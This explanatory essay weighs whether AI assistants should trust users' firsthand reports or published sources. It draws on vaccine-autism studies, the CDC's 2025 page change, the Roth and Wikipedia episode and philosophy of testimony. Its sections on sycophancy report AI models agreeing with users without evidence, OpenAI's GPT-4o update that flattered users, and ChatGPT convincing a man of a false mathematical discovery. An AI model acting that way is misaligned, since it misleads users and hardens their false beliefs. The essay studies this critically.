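# How AI assistants should weigh a user's firsthand knowledge against published consensus

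## What an assistant knows and what a user can add

An AI assistant is a program that converses using a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text. The best known is ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. People ask assistants about medicines, machines, laws and many other things, and the answers rest mostly on what other people have published. Sometimes a user reports something from their own life that the published sources contradict. For example, a user might write that a tablet makes their ears ring, when the leaflet in the box lists no such effect. The assistant can hold to the leaflet and reply that the tablet does not do that, or it can take the user's word. It can also try to give some weight to both, though it is hard to specify how.

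A family doctor would be better placed to assess the same complaint, because they can look in the ear, send the patient for a hearing test, read last year's notes and ask again in two weeks. An assistant has learned from far more text than any doctor has read, but it has very little else to draw on.

### Where the answers come from

The model's general knowledge comes from training data that its developers collect up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. If the manufacturer revised the leaflet a month later, the model on its own will keep producing the old list of effects, with no sign that anything has changed.

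Web search fills part of the gap. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved reply uses a search and gives about 6.97 million. OpenAI marks down a reply from memory that gives the 2022 census figure, about 6.11 million, as probably out of date. But the newer figure is 14 percent higher, and Paraguay's population did not grow that much in about three years, so the figures must come from different methods of counting or estimating. The search found a newer page, but it remains unclear which figure is right.

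Everything the assistant knows about this user comes from what they type, the photographs and files they attach, and, in some products, stored memories of earlier chats. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the assistant "can only rely on what's observable in the current interaction". It rarely knows the user's full situation. It cannot examine the ear, and it usually cannot check who is typing. It will not learn whether the ringing stopped unless the user comes back and reports it.

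Even the name of the tablet comes from the user. In another of the Model Spec's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to ask for the name of the medication rather than guess that it is ibuprofen. An assistant that trusts only the leaflet therefore still has to rely on the user to know which leaflet to consult.

### Five kinds of claim

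A firsthand claim is one based on what the user observed, felt or did, rather than what they read or were told. Users are better placed to make some of these claims than others.

Sensations are the most private kind of firsthand knowledge. A user who says "My ears are ringing" is describing something that, in nearly every case, only they can hear. OpenAI lists subjective experience among the matters on which a definitive answer may be impossible. The user might describe the sensation badly, calling a pulse a ring, or might be lying, but no published source can show that this particular user hears no ringing.

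Observed events are ones that somebody else could also have noticed. Examples include "The ringing began two days after my first tablet" and "the pharmacist gave me white tablets this month and yellow ones last month." Users can misremember these events or miss details, but there may be a receipt or a second witness to check their account against.

People build up local or practical knowledge over many occasions. A farmer who writes that the bottom field floods every March, whatever the flood map shows, is generalizing from many floods and may never have recorded any of them. Very likely nobody else has either, and the only published information about that field may be one coarse map.

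A causal conclusion goes beyond what the user saw or felt. "The tablet makes my ears ring" implies, roughly, that the ringing would not have happened if the user had not taken the tablet, and nobody observed that alternative.

A claimed credential, such as "I'm a pharmacist", describes the speaker rather than the tablet. It affects how far to trust the rest of the message, but anyone can type one. Illingworth (2026) reports in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that researchers from UNESCO and University College London used three kinds of pressure to test whether models would abandon correct answers about climate, and one of them was posing as an expert.

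People mix these categories when they talk. A user might say, "I'm a nurse, and I've seen this tablet make three patients' ears ring within days of starting it." The sentence opens with a credential. The patients' starting the tablet and then complaining are observed events. The ringing is a sensation, but it belongs to the patients, so the nurse is passing on what they told her. The word "make" adds a causal conclusion. The original complaint is a smaller version of this, linking a sensation to an event (the user took the tablet) with a causal claim. An assistant that answers yes or no to the whole sentence is giving one answer to several questions whose right answers may differ.

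### What the leaflet is evidence of

Philosophers use the word testimony for any telling by which one person may come to know something from another. Most people, for example, can know their own date of birth only by testimony. The user's complaint is testimony in this sense, and so is much of the leaflet, though it has passed through several hands. Doctors usually cannot hear the ringing in a patient's ears, so the effect gets onto a leaflet when patients tell somebody about it. On this subject, then, the published sources offer the same kind of evidence as the user's single report, but they draw on many people's reports, which somebody has collected, compared and counted.

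It also matters whether the user is contradicting the published consensus or the record. The published consensus is what most qualified researchers or responsible bodies hold in print at a given time. The record is all the published material an assistant can draw on, through training or search. An assistant has access only to the record, which may lag behind the consensus or misstate it.

A leaflet may not mention ringing in the ears for at least three reasons. Researchers may have looked hard for the effect and found nothing, in which case the user does disagree with the consensus. Or the trials may have been too small to find it. If a tablet makes one patient in every 10,000 hear ringing, a trial that gives it to 2,000 people will see no cases about four times in five, and there may be no consensus on an effect that nobody was in a position to notice. Or the regulator may have added ringing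 to the list recently, in which case the user agrees with the consensus and the assistant's copy of the leaflet is out of date. The reply "the leaflet does not list that" could be accurate about the assistant's copy in all three cases, but in the last two it would mislead a user who took it for a denial.

### Agreement without evidence

If the leaflet is weaker evidence than it looks, an assistant has reason to listen to the user more, but models already tend to agree with people for bad reasons. A model shows factual sycophancy when it endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject, without good evidence for the change.

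Researchers use the bare word "sycophancy" much more loosely. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to anything from accepting a false claim to lavish praise. Forty-four of the papers dealt with a model that contradicts a correct answer in favor of the user's error, which is close to the sense used here. As a result, Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one built around personal advice. The 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed disagreed substantially about which behaviors count, although 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems.

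The last words in the definition of factual sycophancy, "with no good evidence for the change", exclude cases where a model revises its answer because the user supplied information it lacked. Researchers call this in-context updating, and it is what one would want from a model. In both cases an observer sees the user write something and the answer change, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the claim was true, or at least how much the user's evidence was worth. Ye and colleagues describe one attempt to do this, which counts as sycophantic only the part of a shift that exceeds what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, would warrant. They point out that somebody must still decide what the rational shift would have been.

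The tendency to agree comes at least partly from the way developers train assistants. After its first round of training, a model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, have it produce many replies of its own, and adjust it toward the kind that people rate highly. These ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. Suppose that users who hold some mistaken belief approve of a reply that agrees with them 60 times in 100, and of a reply that corrects them 50 times. Training then moves the model toward agreement. Ye and colleagues report that the usual explanation in the literature is that models learn to produce what earns favorable feedback, which is not always what is accurate. The problem is worse in the case of the ringing ears, because the person rating the reply doesn't know whether the tablet is at fault either. They can rate the reply within seconds,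 but the truth about the tablet may take years to emerge, and it never reaches the training process in a form that could correct the rating.

OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model flatter users. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its core training techniques. Willison (2025), a programmer, found that account thin but likened the fuller one OpenAI published in May to a good outage postmortem. In the May account, OpenAI explained that it had begun using ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an additional reward signal. It said that such feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that the new signal may have weakened an older one that had kept sycophancy in check.

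### OpenAI's rule, and what it leaves open

In a March 2026 statement, OpenAI sorted the Model Spec's defaults by how easily a user can change them. A hint in the conversation is enough to change tone and style, but only an explicit instruction overrides truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI's reason is that these two "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it, so that the change is made openly. The version of the Model Spec then in force adds that the factual parts of an answer should not vary with the phrasing of the question, and that the model should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user".

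This is a sensible rule about pressure, but it doesn't settle what to do about evidence. A user who reports ringing ears has given no instruction, so the test of explicitness doesn't apply. The word "solely" allows a model to change its answer because the user told it something informative, but the rule gives no way to measure how informative a complaint about a tablet is. It is also unclear what counts as phrasing. "Does this tablet cause ringing?" and "I took this tablet and my ears rang; does it cause ringing?" could be one question in two wordings, in which case the answers should match, or they could equally be two different questions, the second of which includes a piece of data.

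One of the Model Spec's worked examples comes close to this problem. A user says that television newscasters can read the user's thoughts. In the reply OpenAI approves, the model acknowledges that the user has noticed a link and asks whether the newscasters have ever said nothing related. That is a good reply, but the case is easy because everyone except the user already knows the conclusion is false. In the case of the ringing ears, nobody in the conversation knows whether the user's conclusion is true.

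OpenAI replaced this version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the new version the model should still not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), a new subsection on context explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, but a user's intentions differ from what the user can learn about a drug from their own ears. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers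 and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

An assistant could take four positions on the difficult cases. It might follow the published record, telling the user that ringing is not a listed effect and leaving any revision to the people who collect and check such reports. It might believe the user by default, much as people believe one another, and stop only if it has a specific reason for doubt. It might treat the complaint as evidence and raise its estimate that the tablet causes ringing by as much as that kind of complaint warrants. Or it might divide the claim, accepting that the user took the tablet and that their ears ring, but looking to other evidence for whether the tablet caused the ringing.

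## The case for holding to the published record

On this view, an assistant should change a factual answer only for evidence that other people can check, and a user's word alone is not enough. Suppose the assistant has told a user that ringing in the ears is not a known side effect of their medication. If the user replies with a regulator's notice that adds ringing to the list, the assistant can look up the notice and should change its answer. If the user replies that the assistant misread a table in the leaflet, anyone can reread the table. But if the user replies "it happened to me", nobody else can check the claim, and the answer should stay the same.

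The rule applies to claims about the world, such as whether the tablet causes ringing in the people who take it. The assistant can still accept that the user's ears are ringing. The main argument for the rule doesn't depend on the user lying or misremembering.

### What one family cannot see

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children in *The Lancet*, a medical journal. For eight of them, the parents or a doctor had linked the start of the child's behavioral problems to MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, but parents continued to make the same connection. About half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe that vaccines played a part, according to *Autism and Vaccines*, a much-disputed web page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

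A typical report concerns a toddler who had a few words, got the vaccine, and stopped using the words some weeks later. Even if every detail is accurate, the report describes one child who showed signs of autism after getting the vaccine. To find out whether the vaccine contributed, somebody has to compare the share of vaccinated children who become autistic with the share of unvaccinated children who do. The parents can't observe either group, or how their own child would have developed without the vaccine.

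Parents who notice signs of autism soon after a vaccination can easily mistake a coincidence for a cause. The American Academy of Pediatrics points out that professionals often first identify autism between 12 and 24 months, the age at which children get several key vaccines. Suppose that 1 child in 100 is autistic, that half of those children first show signs during their second year, and that the signs are equally likely to begin in any month of that year. Then about 42 of every 100,000 children vaccinated at 15 months will first show signs in the following month, even if the vaccine has no effect on autism. Each of those 42 families could truthfully report that the signs appeared soon after the vaccine. If the vaccine did cause some cases, those families would report the same thing, so a family's account alone can't show whether the vaccine was the cause.

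Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, compared groups of children that parents cannot observe themselves. They used Denmark's population registers to follow 657,461 children born from 1999 through 2010, from each child's first birthday until August 2013. Doctors diagnosed autism in 6,517 of them, about 1 in 100. The researchers then calculated a hazard ratio, the rate of new diagnoses among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children of the same age. A ratio of 1 means no difference. After adjusting for birth year, sex, other vaccines, autism in siblings and other risk factors, they found a ratio of 0.93, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02.

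Hviid and colleagues also tested versions of an objection many parents would raise, that the vaccine harms only susceptible children and an average over a whole country hides them. They found no consistent increase in autism among children who had an autistic sibling or a high score for other risk factors. They also looked for a cluster of diagnoses in particular periods after vaccination, which we would expect if the parents' accounts were right, and found none.

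The study has limits. The researchers relied on registered diagnoses and did not review individual medical charts. Parents chose whether to vaccinate, so the two groups may differ in ways that the adjustments missed. The upper end of the interval, 1.02, would mean about 2 extra cases per 10,000 children, so the study can't rule out that the vaccine contributed to an individual child's autism. But it tightly limits how often that could happen, which family histories can't do, however many are collected. A later Danish study of 1.2 million children, described in Pharmacy Times, found no link between autism and the aluminum in other vaccines (MMR contains none).

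### Judging a witness from a chat window

The argument about comparison groups covers only causal conclusions. A user doesn't need a control group to know that the pharmacist gave them white tablets this month and yellow ones last month. If the assistant should also hold back from accepting reports like this, another argument is needed. The obvious candidate is that an assistant has very few ways to tell a reliable witness from an unreliable one.

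The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree, the judgment of people qualified to assess them (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He compared the layperson to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses and can learn from others whether each witness was at the scene and how well each one sees.

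Goldman gives an example that resembles an assistant's situation. A driver rests in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby calls out the make and color of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An assistant has to judge a user's report without being able to check whether the user could see what they describe.

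Arguments are the easiest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence for an assistant to get. A user can explain why they blame the tablet, and the assistant may be able to assess the reasoning better than most laypeople could. Goldman distinguishes this from a less direct method, where a listener who can't follow the argument infers expertise from how well somebody argues. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. This risk is greater in a chat, because the user may have had another chatbot write the message.

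Credentials and interests are harder for an assistant to assess. It usually can't check a claimed credential, and a user who is suing the manufacturer may not mention the lawsuit. Researchers usually have to disclose who paid for their work. Hviid and colleagues, for example, name the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Danish Ministry of Health as funders. Disclosure doesn't remove the bias. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. This is a serious weakness in the record, and anyone who relies on it has to discount company-funded results, but they can at least find out which results those are.

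Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Only an expert can work out today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain date in 2130, but on that date anyone there can see whether the expert was right. A farmer could build up the same kind of record by predicting floods. To use that record, an assistant would have to store the predictions and then learn what happened from someone other than the farmer, but most chats end long before it could do so.

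### When agreement adds nothing

The number of people who agree must be weighed more carefully, because both sides appeal to it. Many parents blame MMR, and many scientists disagree with them. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show that additional agreement can add no evidence. The ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. The endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a second, equally reliable expert independently endorses the claim, the two endorsements together have a ratio of 4 times 4, or 16.

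Now suppose the second expert simply repeats the first. To find the joint ratio, Goldman takes the chance that the second expert agrees with the first when the claim is true, divides it by the chance of agreement when the claim is false, and multiplies the first expert's ratio by the result. For a blind follower both chances are 1, so the joint ratio stays at 4. It also stays at 4 if the second expert repeats the first only 40 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, because the two chances cancel. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree in either case a non-discriminating reflector.

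David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind this is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is easy to apply too quickly. Someone who follows one expert out of ten because that expert has often been right provides a little evidence about the expert, so the two chances in Goldman's formula are no longer equal.

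Parents who blame the MMR vaccine for their child's autism each watched a different child, so they are independent witnesses to when the signs began. But many of them had already heard the theory that the vaccine causes autism, and a parent who knows the theory and sees signs appear after the vaccination is likely to blame the vaccine whether or not it is the cause. A thousand such reports are therefore good evidence about timing but add little about the cause. The published record can have the same problem. When a hundred web pages repeat one press release, an assistant that counts pages will overrate the consensus.

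An assistant that agrees with whatever the user believes repeats true and false beliefs alike. This is hard for the user to notice because the reply is fluent, includes new examples, and looks like a second opinion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how this affects a user who reasons perfectly. The user starts with some real data, such as a child's loss of words, picks a hypothesis *h\** with a probability that matches how likely the data make it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h\** and supply further data at the frequencies found in the world. Over many exchanges, the user would move toward the hypothesis that best fits the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies data that would be expected if *h\** were true.

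The user takes these examples for a fair sample and updates on them by Bayes' rule. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over all users and the hypotheses they might pick, beliefs end up exactly where they started, even though each user grows steadily surer of the hypothesis they began with. The user's only mistake is about how the chatbot chose the examples. The result doesn't depend on wishful thinking or on the chatbot stating anything false.

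Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online. Each participant tried to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. For one group, the researchers told the chatbot to pick sequences that fit the participant's guess, so somebody who guessed "up by two" might see 8-10-12. A second group saw sequences that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14, and a third saw sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers. The fourth group's chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and flattering, and the fifth group's had no special instructions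 about which sequences to choose.

With random sequences, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule, compared with 14.1 percent with sequences that broke the guess, 11.8 percent with the flattering chatbot, 8.4 percent with sequences that fit the guess, and 5.9 percent with the ordinary chatbot. Average confidence fell by 56.8 points among people who saw random sequences. It rose by 9.5 points among those who saw only sequences that fit the guess and by 5.4 points among users of the ordinary chatbot, nearly all of whom were wrong.

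The task was abstract, took about five minutes and had nothing at stake. Some comparisons are also weak. The difference in discovery between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be chance, and more people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random group (16.1 percent) than in the fitting group (1.8 percent). But dropouts can't plausibly explain a fivefold gap in discovery between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot.

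The most successful chatbot in the experiment ignored the participant's beliefs, as this position recommends. For the vaccine case, the experiment suggests that an assistant should not answer a worried parent by finding ten more stories like theirs. An assistant that echoes a user's beliefs can do real harm, as when ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian, in 2025 that he had made a great mathematical discovery.

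Still, the experiment supports only part of the position. The random sequences came from the true rule, whereas an assistant has to draw its examples from the record, which may be wrong or out of date. In the mathematical model, the user's first observation is real evidence, and the harm comes from what the chatbot adds to it. An assistant could avoid that harm by not echoing the user, while still giving the observation some weight.

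### Philip Roth and Wikipedia

Wikipedia has followed nearly the same rule for over twenty years. Its verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that information in an article comes from a reliable published source. Editors may not add something only because they know it from personal experience, however sure they are.

The novelist Philip Roth encountered the policy in 2012, when someone acting for him asked Wikipedia to remove a claim from its article on his novel *The Human Stain*. The novel follows a professor who hides that he comes from a Black family, and the article connected the character with Anatole Broyard, a *New York Times* critic who had also concealed his Black ancestry. By Roth's account, an administrator acknowledged that an author is the greatest authority on their own work, "but we require secondary sources."

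Roth answered that September with an open letter on *The New Yorker*'s website. He wrote that he had barely known Broyard, and that the book grew out of something that happened to a friend, the Princeton sociologist Melvin Tumin. In 1985 Tumin had asked his class whether two students who had never attended were "spooks". Both turned out to be Black, and he spent months defending himself against a charge of hate speech.

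The editors had better reasons than the exchange suggests. They could not tell whether a stranger's message came from Roth, and people often pose as the subject of an article in order to change it. Several reviewers had also compared the character to Broyard in print. Roth could say what had been in his own mind, but critics had still seen the resemblance, and an article on a novel ought to cover what critics made of it. Authors also care how people read their books, so they have a reason to prefer one account of a book's origins to another.

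Still, the administrator was stricter than the policy required. Wikipedia lets editors cite what people publish about themselves, within limits, if nobody can reasonably doubt who wrote it. A note on a website known to be Roth's might have been enough. Once the letter appeared, editors cited it and added his account to the article.

Roth's letter gave no new proof of what he was thinking when he wrote the book. But it established that the claim came from him, and it put his name to a story about a known event at a named university, where people who remembered it could object. Publication therefore adds some evidence, even when the claim itself doesn't change. But few people can get a letter into *The New Yorker*, so an assistant that followed the administrator's version of the rule would reject claims from nearly everyone in Roth's position, including people with nothing to gain from the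 answer.

An encyclopedia also has a reason to be strict that an assistant partly lacks. Wikipedia's editors write one text for all readers, so a false claim can mislead all of them. An assistant writes each reply for one person, so it can tell a novelist that critics have suggested Broyard as the model for a character while accepting the novelist's account of their own intentions. On the other hand, hundreds of editors can notice and undo a bad change to an article, while usually only the user reads the chat.

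### Whose record counts

Holding to the published record is only as reliable as the record itself, and somebody has to decide which publications belong to it. For health questions in the United States, the CDC was an obvious choice. Until November 2025, its page on autism and vaccines included the statement that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" (quoted by Good Morning America).

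On November 19, 2025, the CDC replaced its page on autism and vaccines with one that called the claim that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do. Asuka Koda of CNN reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, had directed the change, and that his department said it reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". The CDC kept the headline "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk, with a footnote saying the headline remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. FactCheck.org, a University of Pennsylvania project, concluded in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* that the new page misled readers.

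The agency edited the page again in July 2026. Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the updated version still described the claim as not evidence-based. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by mid-August, Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence linking vaccines and autism.

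An assistant that treated the CDC's statements as the published record would have reversed its answer to parents overnight, without any new study data. If a cabinet secretary can change the record by order, it is hard to see why it deserves more trust than a parent who at least saw what happened.

The best reply is that holding to the published record means relying on evidence that others can check, not deferring to an institution. That standard applies to a health secretary as much as to a user. An instruction from Kennedy is only his word, and officials add no independent evidence by putting it on a website because he told them to. The assistant should look at the studies behind the page, since the information in the Danish registers was the same on November 20 as on November 18.

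Looking past the page also means taking its checkable criticisms seriously. CDC objects that the MMR studies are observational, that other countries follow different vaccine schedules, and that the studies don't account for vulnerable subgroups. On subgroups, CDC overlooks that Hviid and colleagues tested several of them. The other two objections are real limitations, but neither is evidence of harm. No study can shrink its margin of error to zero, so "not ruled out" is true of every possible side effect of every medicine.

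The page does have a point about some other vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government, judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. There was little research on that question, whereas researchers had studied MMR thoroughly and found no link. The later Danish study of aluminum adds some of the missing evidence, because the combined vaccine contains aluminum. An assistant that worked from the studies would report this difference in the evidence, and its answer would match neither version of the CDC's page.

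This reply saves the position, but it changes what the assistant has to do. An assistant that can weigh a government web page against the studies behind it is judging evidence for itself, so it needs a reason to give a user's report no weight. A defender can answer that one report is such weak evidence, and false reports are so easy to write, that an assistant talking to millions of people will make fewer mistakes by ignoring them. The defender can add that the report can still be useful to others. Drug regulators collect suspected side effects from patients, and if enough people report ringing ears, they can check whether the number is higher than expected by chance and, if it is, have the leaflet changed.

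That answer works best where someone collects the reports. Even then, the process can take years, and experts have sometimes dismissed witnesses who turned out to be right. The farmer whose bottom field floods every March has nowhere to send a report, and if the assistant won't take the farmer's word, it has to rely on the coarse map.

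## The case for believing the user by default

A second view is that the assistant should believe the farmer, because a sincere report deserves belief unless the hearer has a specific reason to doubt it. The assistant has never seen the bottom field, but it has no specific reason to think the farmer is lying or confused, so it should help the farmer plan for a wet March.

On this view, a general source counts against a user's report only if it covers the user's case and would probably look different if the report were true. The coarse map doesn't meet that standard, because a single level of risk for a whole square kilometer can be right about the area while the farmer is right about one low corner of it. Neither does a leaflet based on trials too small to catch a rare side effect. The Danish study of MMR does meet it, so someone who holds this view can still doubt a parent who blames the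 vaccine, while accepting the parent's account of when the child stopped talking. The first two views therefore give much the same answer about MMR, but they disagree about fields, rare side effects and many other things that nobody has studied closely.

### Reid's two principles

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the classic case for default trust in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He thought nature gives people two matching dispositions. The first, which he called the principle of veracity, is to tell the truth. Telling the truth takes no effort, he argued, and even the worst people lie only when something tempts them to. He estimated that even great liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. The second disposition, the principle of credulity, is to believe what other people say.

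Reid gave three arguments that people's trust in what others say doesn't come from experience or reasoning. First, experience covers only the past, and it can't by itself assure anyone that people who are free to lie will go on telling the truth. A promise to be honest wouldn't help, because the hearer would have to trust the promise. Second, if people learned to trust by reasoning, small children would trust least and the most experienced adults would trust most, but Reid saw the opposite. Third, a hearer with no inclination to believe or disbelieve would need positive evidence for every statement, and Reid thought most people could not find such evidence for a thousandth of what they hear.

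Reid wrote that children's credulity has no limit until they meet with deceit, and that experience then restrains it. In *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, Diller (2010) restates the principle as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", that people learn when to override. Two people who both follow the rule may therefore treat the same statement differently if their experience differs.

If people usually tell the truth when nothing tempts them to lie, as the principle of veracity holds, then anyone who listens to them has a reason to start from trust. This applies to an AI assistant too, because its users are mostly human. People's inclination to believe each other doesn't give the assistant the same reason, because it doesn't show that they ought to believe each other, and an assistant has whatever inclination its developers train into it.

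### Why nobody can check first

Reid's contemporary David Hume thought instead that people rely on testimony because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, since it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony justifies belief in its own right, as eyesight does.

In *Testimony* (1992), the Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady attacked Hume's explanation that we trust reports because experience shows that they match the facts. Coady asked whose experience Hume meant. If it is the experience of humanity as a whole, the argument is circular, because each of us knows what other people have observed only by being told. If it is one person's own experience, there is far too little of it, because nobody has personally checked a fair sample of what they believe about history, medicine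 and distant countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the difficulty with a hearer who asks Bill whether Alice tells the truth, then has to ask Carly about Bill, and ends up either back at Alice or looking for a fourth person.

Coady also argued that reports could not be wholly unreliable. Reductionists treat reliability as something to discover, so they have to allow that a community's reports might never match the facts. But children learn what "rain" means by hearing people use the word when it is raining. If nobody's statements had any connection with the facts, nobody could learn the language, and an outsider could not tell that the sounds were reports. Having a language therefore requires some general link between what people say and what is true. This argument concerns reports in general, and any particular one may still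 be false.

The argument about checking applies even more strongly to an assistant than to a person. A person can go and look at a few fields, but a language model learned nearly everything it knows from text that people wrote. Strict reductionists require reasons for trust that don't themselves rest on testimony, and a model held to that standard could not accept the farmer's report, the flood map or the leaflet. A defender of the published record who objects that the assistant has only the farmer's word therefore needs to explain why the map deserves more trust. The defender can point to surveyors, reviewers and other people who could have caught a mistake. That checking makes the map better evidence than an unchecked report of the same kind, but the farmer's report is still evidence, especially about a corner of land that no surveyor visited.

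The American philosopher Tyler Burge gave a more abstract argument in 1993. His acceptance principle was that a person who understands what somebody presents as true is entitled to accept it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that reason aims at truth, so a rational source is to some degree a source of truth. Anyone who understands a message therefore has some ground for accepting it. Burge called this ground an entitlement to distinguish it from a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares this distinction to the one between externalist and internalist justification, which means roughly that a hearer can have an entitlement without being able to state what it rests on.

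Burge's first step was safer in 1993 than it is now. Anyone can now have a chatbot write a fluent account of a flood that never happened, and a program can submit a thousand such accounts in an afternoon. Intelligible text still usually comes from a person who wants to communicate something, but an assistant has less reason to assume so than a reader had then.

### The charge of gullibility

The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objects that default trust makes people gullible. A hearer who needs no positive reason to believe a speaker could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger on a random website, provided nothing about the post looked wrong. She thinks an adult needs some reason to believe that the speaker is reliable on the subject. Such reasons don't have to lead back into Coady's circle, since someone whose friend often announces new pets can visit and see the animals.

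Fricker adds that testimony is too varied for a single verdict. Most people are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics. This is a serious problem for a default that treats every firsthand claim alike, since users are likewise more reliable when they say "my ears are ringing" than when they say "the tablet did it."

Anti-reductionists reply that the default no longer applies when the hearer ought to have a reason for doubt, even one the hearer hasn't thought of. For example, anyone who knows what the internet is like ought to be wary of a random blogger. Some anti-reductionists also require the hearer to stay alert for signs of error. They argue that Fricker's standard is too strict, since a tourist who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in following the directions despite knowing next to nothing about the stranger. Several philosophers also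 cite psychological research suggesting that people are bad at spotting false statements. If justified trust depended on spotting them, people would have far less justification than they suppose, although other researchers dispute that reading of the evidence.

The reply about bloggers depends on the hearer knowing something about blogs. The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey devised a case in which the hearer knows nothing relevant. Aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder, who has no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries, write fiction or use English words to mean something else, has no reason to doubt it. Believing the notebook would still be foolish, so having no reason to doubt a report can't be enough to justify believing it.

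Lackey concludes that the speaker must actually be reliable and the hearer must have some reason for trust that doesn't come from testimony. That reason only has to be good enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, so it can be much weaker than the evidence Fricker asks for. The tourist has such a reason, because people on a street often know the area and rarely gain anything by misdirecting visitors. Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that hybrid views like this still suffer in various ways from the problems that motivated them.

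The farmer's message is much more like the stranger's directions than the alien notebook. The assistant has learned a lot about what farmers notice and what they are likely to get wrong. Almost all of this knowledge came from text, so on a strict reading it doesn't meet Lackey's requirement, but neither do the assistant's reasons for trusting the map. If we relax the requirement for both, the assistant's reasons for trusting the farmer easily meet it. The other half of Lackey's condition, that the speaker is reliable, is harder because the assistant can't make the farmer reliable and usually won't find out whether the farmer is.

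### Disbelief and prejudice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that a hearer who wrongly disbelieves someone can do them an injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. This harms the speaker, and the hearer misses out on what the speaker knew. Fricker distinguishes testimonial injustice from hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make others understand an experience because their society has no adequate concepts for it.

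*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies both ideas to systems that generate text and images. It opens with Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about discolored, foul-smelling tap water until researchers found high levels of lead. It then argues that generative AI can cause injustice in four ways. A model can repeat prejudices from its training data. People can use it to fabricate material that discredits a group. It can misrepresent experiences that it has no adequate concepts for. And it can give some people worse access to information than others, for instance because of the language they speak.

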